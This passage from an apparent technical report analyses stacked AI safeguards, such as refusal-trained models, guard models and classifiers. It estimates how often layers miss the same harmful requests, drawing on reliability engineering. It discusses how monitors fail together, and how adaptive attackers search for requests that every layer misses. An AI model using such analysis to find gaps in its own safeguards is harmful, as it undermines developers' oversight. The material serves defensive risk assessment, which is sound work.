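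For this purpose, confidence did better than the six questions, which did no better than random selection. Yadav attributes confidence's advantage to a coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, only about 24% of raters called it toxic. Its least certain verdicts therefore fell in the range where review saved money. A developer with accurate probabilities should calculate the expected costs directly. Someone who wants people to settle contested policy questions needs a measure of disagreement instead, even if those reviews don't save money.

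### Choosing a second layer

The costs of misses and false refusals also determine whether a second layer is worth adding. If any layer can refuse and both layers have the same miss rate $p$ and false refusal rate $q$, the second layer catches an extra share of harmful requests equal to

$$p(1-p)(1-\phi_{\text{miss}})$$

and wrongly refuses an extra share of acceptable requests equal to

$$q(1-q)(1-\phi_{\text{refuse}}).$$

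The table uses a hypothetical set of 10,000 borderline requests, of which 2,000 should be stopped. Each layer errs on 10% of the requests that should be stopped and 10% of those that should be allowed. The net benefit is the value of the extra catches minus the harm from the extra false refusals, with each false refusal counted as 1.

| Phi for misses | Phi for false refusals | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra false refusals | Net benefit if a miss costs 5 | Net benefit if a miss costs 3 |
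|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.43 | about 103 | about 410 | about +100 | about −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 180 | 720 | +180 | −180 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 180 | about 410 | about +490 | about +130 |

In the first two rows, each extra harmful request caught comes with four extra false refusals. Making the second layer more independent on both kinds of request increases the gain when a miss does more harm than four false refusals, and increases the loss when it does less. The best second layer would miss different harmful requests from the first but wrongly refuse the same acceptable ones, as in the last row. A developer therefore has to measure phi for both misses and false refusals.

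The share of harmful requests matters just as much. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested two scanners for packages that add skills to AI agents. Each scanner had two stages, and either stage could withhold a package. One scanner missed 1.7% of harmful packages but withheld 53.3% of harmless ones, while the other missed 18.3% and withheld 20.0%. If 1% of packages were harmful, the stricter scanner would withhold about 200 more harmless packages for each additional harmful one it caught. The test had only 60 packages of each kind, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

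Two safeguard stacks are easiest to compare at the same total false refusal rate. If a developer accepts a total of 10%, two layers whose false refusals overlap completely can each refuse 10% of acceptable requests, while two independent layers can each refuse only about 5.1%. The developer may therefore have to make both independent layers more permissive, so that each misses more harmful requests, which removes part of the benefit of diverse errors.

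When a miss could be catastrophic, a developer may accept many false refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked for this reason, and expected legitimate users to find it frustrating. It sent blocked queries to a weaker model, which made each false refusal less disruptive. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more benign uses, and the update cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. False refusals also had a commercial cost. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

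A very strict layer can also hide another layer's false refusals. Suppose one layer wrongly refuses 20% of acceptable biology questions, and a second refuses 10%, all of them among the first layer's 20%. If the developer cut the first layer's rate to 3%, users would still be refused on at least 10% of acceptable questions. The developer would have to improve both layers for users to get the full benefit.

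Another option is to refuse a request only if two layers flag it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens every exchange with a probe that needs little compute. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger check, which combines the probe with a classifier. The first stage can flag more harmless exchanges because its flags don't lead directly to refusals. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than its predecessor's.

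This arrangement reverses the effects of correlation. If two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable ones, false refusals fall to 1% but misses rise to 19%, because a miss by either layer lets the request through. Overlap in the layers' misses now lowers the overall miss rate, while overlap in their false flags raises the rate of false refusals. The first layer needs a very low miss rate because the second checks only the requests that the first flags. If the first misses 1% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones, and the second misses 10% and wrongly flags 1%, independent errors would give 10.9% misses and 0.1% false refusals.

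## Choosing a dependence assumption for ordinary borderline traffic

A developer often knows how many harmful requests each safeguard misses, but not how many of them get past both. Estimating the risk of the stack then means assuming something about the overlap. Suppose a main model with refusal training misses 8% of the borderline requests that should be stopped, and a guard model misses 12% of them. For any two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the joint miss rate must lie within these limits:

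$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; \text{joint miss rate} \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2).$$

In this case, the joint miss rate can be anything from zero to 8%. It reaches 8% if the guard misses everything the main model misses.

The lower limit is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, because some of the misses must then overlap. This happened when Yang tested safeguards on another team's shell scripts. The rule list missed 431 of 558 scripts and the weakest judge missed 407, so at least 280 scripts must have got past both.

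### Independence

Multiplying 8% by 12% gives a joint miss rate of 0.96%. This would be right if one of the layers had the same chance of missing each request. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) explains that two systems then fail independently, even if the other system is much more likely to fail on some cases than on others. This condition is unlikely to hold for borderline requests, since some give far clearer signs of harm than others.

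Some assessors multiply miss rates anyway but start from cautious estimates. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (pfd is the probability of failure on demand), call this an informal approach that relies on the hope that the caution will outweigh any dependence. They propose that assessors state how strongly they believe a pair is "not worse than independence", which at least lets others challenge the assumption.

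Using conservative estimates of each layer's miss rate may not make up for assuming that the layers err independently. If each rate came from a test on 400 requests, the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% and 16%, and their product would be 1.7%. But if the two layers' errors were as correlated as those of the median pair of judges in Yang's data, with a phi of 0.43, the joint miss rate would be 4.8%.

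### A common-cause fraction

Reliability engineers face the same problem with duplicated hardware, because a single cause, such as corrosion, can disable every copy at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. A widely used model splits a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part, $(1-\beta)\lambda$, and a common-cause part, $\beta\lambda$, where the beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of the component's failures that have a common cause.

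Safeguards usually have unequal miss rates, so a developer has to choose which rate to multiply by $\beta$. Using the smaller one ensures that $\beta = 1$ gives the worst case. The probability that a common cause defeats both layers is then $c = \beta\min(p_1,p_2)$, and

$$\text{joint miss rate} = c + (1-c)\,q_1q_2, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i-c}{1-c},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the layers' miss rates when the common cause is absent. With $\beta$ at 15%, $c$ is 1.2% and the joint miss rate is 1.9%, twice the figure for independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers safety at the Large Hadron Collider's underground experiments, warns that even a small common-cause term can dominate when the independent failure rates are low.

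Engineers set $\beta$ from field data and expert judgement, then adjust it with checklists. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures as independent or dependent. They recommended $\beta$ values of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, whereas an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. Earlier reliability estimates may therefore have been too optimistic. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of component. The study's checklists adjust the general values for local conditions such as the equipment's design, environment and maintenance.

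Developers of safeguards have no comparable field data, and a value for valves or gas detectors tells them nothing about guard models. They can fit $\beta$ to test results by solving the formula above for $c$:

$$c = \frac{\text{joint miss rate} - p_1p_2}{1-p_1-p_2+\text{joint miss rate}}.$$

In Yang's study, the judges Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% and jointly missed 5.2%, which gives a $\beta$ of about 46%. Using that value for the main model and guard gives a joint miss rate of 4.1%. For the rule list and Opus, the fitted $\beta$ is slightly below zero, which is outside the range allowed for $\beta$. Because the values vary so much within a single study, no general value would suit every pair. A list of what two safeguards have in common can suggest which pairs should get a higher $\beta$, but nobody has calibrated such a list against joint misses.

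### Bounds from difficulty

The difficulty model offers a way to limit the joint miss rate without testing the two layers together. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities that safeguards of each kind miss a given request. If the two err independently on any given request, their expected joint miss rate is $E[\theta_1\theta_2]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E[\theta_1\theta_2] \le \sqrt{E[\theta_1^2]\,E[\theta_2^2]}.$$

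Each term under the root is the expected joint miss rate of two independently built safeguards of the same kind. The bound holds whether or not the same requests are hard for both kinds.

Suppose the developer has estimated each layer's miss rate for three groups of borderline requests that should be stopped.

| Share of requests | Main model misses | Guard misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 70% |
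| 15% | 16% | 30% |
| 80% | 4% | 5% |
| All | 8% | 12% |

The next table shows how the bound tightens as the developer learns more, assuming for now that requests within a group are equally hard.

| What the developer knows, besides the average miss rates | Highest possible joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| The guard never misses any request more than 70% of the time | 5.6% |
| The guard's miss rate in each group | 4.4% |
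| For each layer, the ratio between its highest and lowest miss rates | 3.6% |
| Both layers' miss rates in each group | 2.6% |

The 5.6% is 70% of the main model's 8% miss rate. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) uses this kind of bound for two programs with the same pattern of difficulty. The 4.4% comes from a method that Bishop and colleagues call "bin-filling", which puts as many of the main model's misses as possible where the guard is weakest. At worst, the main model's misses fill the whole first group (5% of all requests), and the remaining 3% fall in the second. The guard misses 70% of those in the first group and 30% of those in the second, which gives 3.5% + 0.9% = 4.4%.

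The 3.6% uses another result from Bishop and Strigini. If $k$ is the ratio between the miss rates on the hardest and easiest requests, then for average miss rates up to $2/(k+1)$,

$$E[\theta^2] \le \frac{(k+1)^2}{4k}\,p^2.$$

In a collection of about 3,000 programs written for one simple problem, $k$ was only 2.25, so two programs would on average fail together at most 17% more often than independent ones. Safeguards probably have a much higher $k$, because almost none of them would miss the plainest requests. If $k$ were 100 for both layers, this method would give a bound of about 9%, which is weaker than the 8% bound that already follows from the miss rates.

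The 2.6% in the last row depends on the assumption that requests within a group are equally hard. As a check, Littlewood and colleagues suggest multiplying the two miss rates within each group and averaging over the groups, which also gives 2.6%. They treat this result as the lowest joint failure rate that a developer should be allowed to claim, because difficulty usually varies within groups too. The supposed upper bound is therefore almost the same as the lowest defensible claim and provides no safety margin.

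Shared noise, such as a common tendency to underrate harm in fiction, would also break the assumption that the layers err independently on each request. Bishop and Strigini say there is no credible way yet to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application. These bounds are therefore more useful for checking someone else's claim than for setting the figure in a risk estimate.

### Counting the joint misses

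Now suppose the developer runs both layers on the same 400 borderline requests, all labelled by people as ones to stop. The main model misses 32, the guard misses 48, and 18 get past both. The joint miss rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 7.0%. Independent layers would share about four misses, so the test clearly rules out independence. Phi is about 0.40.

| Assumption | Joint miss rate | Joint misses per 10,000 such requests |
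|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.96% | 96 |
| Beta factor of 15%, as for some oil and gas equipment | 1.9% | about 190 |
| Difficulty bound from the three groups | 2.6% | about 260 |
| Beta factor of 46%, as for two of Yang's judges | 4.1% | about 410 |
| Measured joint rate | 4.5% | 450 |
| Upper confidence limit of the measured rate | 7.0% | about 700 |
| Worst case | 8% | 800 |

The developer should use 4.5% as the best estimate and 7.0% where a cautious figure is needed. Neither figure requires a theory of why the layers fail together. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* describes this as treating the system as a black box, and warns that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor needs about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and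 about 46,000 for at most once in 10,000. But joint misses on borderline requests are common enough for a few hundred cases to be informative.

A smaller test can show whether the guard helps at all. The developer runs the guard only on a representative sample of harmful requests that the main model has missed. In the example, the guard catches 14 of 32, or 44%, with a confidence interval from about 26% to 62%. It misses the other 56%. Since the main model misses 8% of harmful requests, the joint miss rate is 56% of 8%, which is the same 4.5%.

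### Whether the worst case should be the default

Without joint data, a cautious assessor would assume complete overlap and put the joint miss rate at 8%. Bishop and Strigini likewise find that when nothing is known about how difficulty varies, a pair of programs might be no better on average than one. Any lower figure needs evidence, and agreeing to one in advance removes a reason to collect that evidence. Dung and Mai say developers should proceed more cautiously with potentially catastrophic systems if their safety techniques share many failures, which developers can't rule out before checking.

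Complete overlap also occurs in practice. Opus and GPT-5.5 missed exactly the same harmful actions in Yang's third test set when escalations counted as catches, though each missed at most eight of the 87.

The main objection to this worst-case assumption is that it ignores the benefit of a useful second layer. In the worked case, the guard catches 44% of the main model's misses, but the worst-case calculation assumes it catches none. The calculation still includes the guard's false refusals, so a developer who relied on it would remove the guard or never add it. The worst case is also usually wrong as an estimate. Even Opus and Sonnet, the pair whose misses overlapped most in Yang's pooled results, jointly missed 49 actions, compared with 59 if the overlap had been complete.

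Aviation shows that a developer can add a layer without claiming credit for it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, civil aviation guidelines let a company claim a benefit from running differently written programs side by side only if it demonstrates that benefit. Airbus used such programs in the flight controls of several aircraft, although the aircraft's certification didn't depend on them. Boeing decided against them for its 777, partly because keeping the teams writing them apart would have limited communication between software and system engineers. A company with less at stake than Airbus might not bother to add a layer if it gets no credit for it.

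For ordinary borderline traffic, a developer can reasonably use the worst case as a temporary figure in a risk assessment, but should decide whether to add a guard using a best estimate of what it would catch. For two layers that are both language models, a phi of 0.4 to 0.5 is a reasonable planning value given the judges in Yang's study, and would put the joint miss rate here at about 4.5% to 5.4%. The developer can then replace both the worst case and this estimate with a measured rate. Keeping the worst case is easier to justify when harmful requests are too rare for anyone to collect enough to measure that rate.

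The 8% is an estimate, and if it came from 400 requests, the true rate could be as high as 11%. A cautious assessor without joint data should therefore use 11%. The joint test lowers that cautious figure to 7.0%.

### Separate branches for incidental and deliberate requests

A measured joint rate applies only to the kind of traffic it came from. A risk model should therefore have separate branches for incidental and deliberate requests. The next table shows a hypothetical month of harmful requests.

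| | 1,800 incidental requests | 200 deliberate requests | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model misses | 144 (8%) | 120 (60%) | 264 (13.2%) |
| Guard misses | 216 (12%) | 140 (70%) | 356 (17.8%) |
| Both miss | 81 (4.5%) | 88 (44%) | 169 (8.5%) |
| Phi | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The phi for all requests is higher than the phi in either branch. Much of it arises because deliberate requests are harder for both layers. Littlewood and colleagues give a formula that separates this effect from the overlap within groups. Here it splits the joint miss rate of 8.45% into

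$$\underbrace{2.35\%}_{\text{multiplication}} + \underbrace{2.71\%}_{\text{difference between branches}} + \underbrace{3.39\%}_{\text{overlap within branches}}.$$

If the developer used the overall phi of 0.47 in each branch, the estimated joint miss rates would be 5.1% for incidental requests and 53% for deliberate ones, both too high. The overall joint miss rate of 8.5% would also be wrong if the mix of requests changed. With 400 deliberate requests and 1,600 incidental ones, the true rate would be 12.4%, even though neither layer had changed.

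Phi is also a poor guide to which branch is more dangerous. It is much lower for deliberate requests, even though the share that gets through is nearly ten times as large as in the other branch.

Because attackers keep trying, the deliberate branch should count whole attempts to obtain something harmful, however many requests each involves:

$$\text{expected harmful successes} = N_{\text{inc}}\,J_{\text{inc}} + N_{\text{del}}\,S_{\text{del}}.$$

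$N_{\text{inc}}$ is the number of incidental harmful requests and $J_{\text{inc}}$ is their joint miss rate. $N_{\text{del}}$ is the number of deliberate campaigns and $S_{\text{del}}$ is the chance that a campaign eventually succeeds. If a missed incidental request and a successful campaign would do different amounts of harm, the developer should weight each term by that harm.

$S_{\text{del}}$ has to come from tests in which people or programs adapt their requests to the whole stack. Yang warns that results without an adaptive attacker do not bound what an attacker could achieve by searching for requests that every layer misses. Without such tests, the cautious assumption is that a persistent attacker succeeds.

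Sorting past requests into the two branches takes some judgement. A series of rewordings after a refusal suggests a deliberate attempt, but a frustrated nurse might also rephrase a question. If many cases are unclear, the developer can calculate the risk twice, once with all the unclear cases in one branch and once with all of them in the other.

### When to measure again

Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every fix, and counting only the tests it has passed since that fix. The same rule suits safeguards, because a small modification can change their errors considerably. The developer can often reuse the labelled requests, depending on what has changed.

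| Change | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| New version, prompt or threshold for any layer | Run every layer again on the saved requests |
| New safety policy | Relabel the saved requests, then run every layer |
| New users, languages or product features | Label a fresh sample of traffic, then run every layer |
| Fewer or slower human reviewers | Recalculate the joint miss rate with fewer escalations counted as catches |

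Changes to prompts and traffic are easy to overlook because the model stays the same, but even rewording a prompt can change many of a judge's verdicts. On changes in traffic, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites a study that compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges did substantially worse when the data was both unfamiliar and ambiguous in meaning, which could easily happen with borderline requests from a new group of users.

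Even a change in how the developer runs a model can affect how often it errs. Two of Yang's tests used the same recorded version of Sonnet with different set-ups. Sonnet wrongly flagged 6 of 379 acceptable actions in one test and 76 in the other.

Some changes happen without notice. Yang requested a DeepSeek model by a general name, and the log showed that a specific version, deepseek-v4-flash, had answered every call. The developer should log the version that answers each request and rerun the saved set at fixed intervals. The developer should also add new requests to the set from time to time, because it stops being a fair test once developers have tuned a layer on it.

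### Errors to look for in a review

Someone checking a developer's risk estimate should look for these errors:

- The developer multiplied the layers' average miss rates because the layers come from different companies or work differently, without counting joint misses.
- The miss rates come from different sets of requests. If the main model's 8% comes from clear requests and the guard's 12% from borderline ones, the joint miss rate on borderline traffic could be as high as 12%.
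- The joint miss rate is impossible. It can't be higher than the smaller single rate on the same requests, or lower than $p_1+p_2-1$.
- The claimed rate is lower than the figure from multiplying within groups of requests and averaging, and the developer has no joint measurement to support it.
- The developer took a beta factor from another industry, or from a different pair of safeguards, and presented it as a measurement.
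- A small test found no significant correlation, and the developer treated this as proof of independence.
- The estimate gives a measured joint rate without its upper confidence limit.
- The main model's miss rate already includes the effect of the guard, perhaps because the provider runs it automatically, and the developer then credited the guard a second time.
- Escalations count as catches, although nobody would review them before the user receives an answer.
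- The developer used a rate from incidental requests to estimate the risk from attackers.
- A layer, the policy or the traffic has changed since the test.
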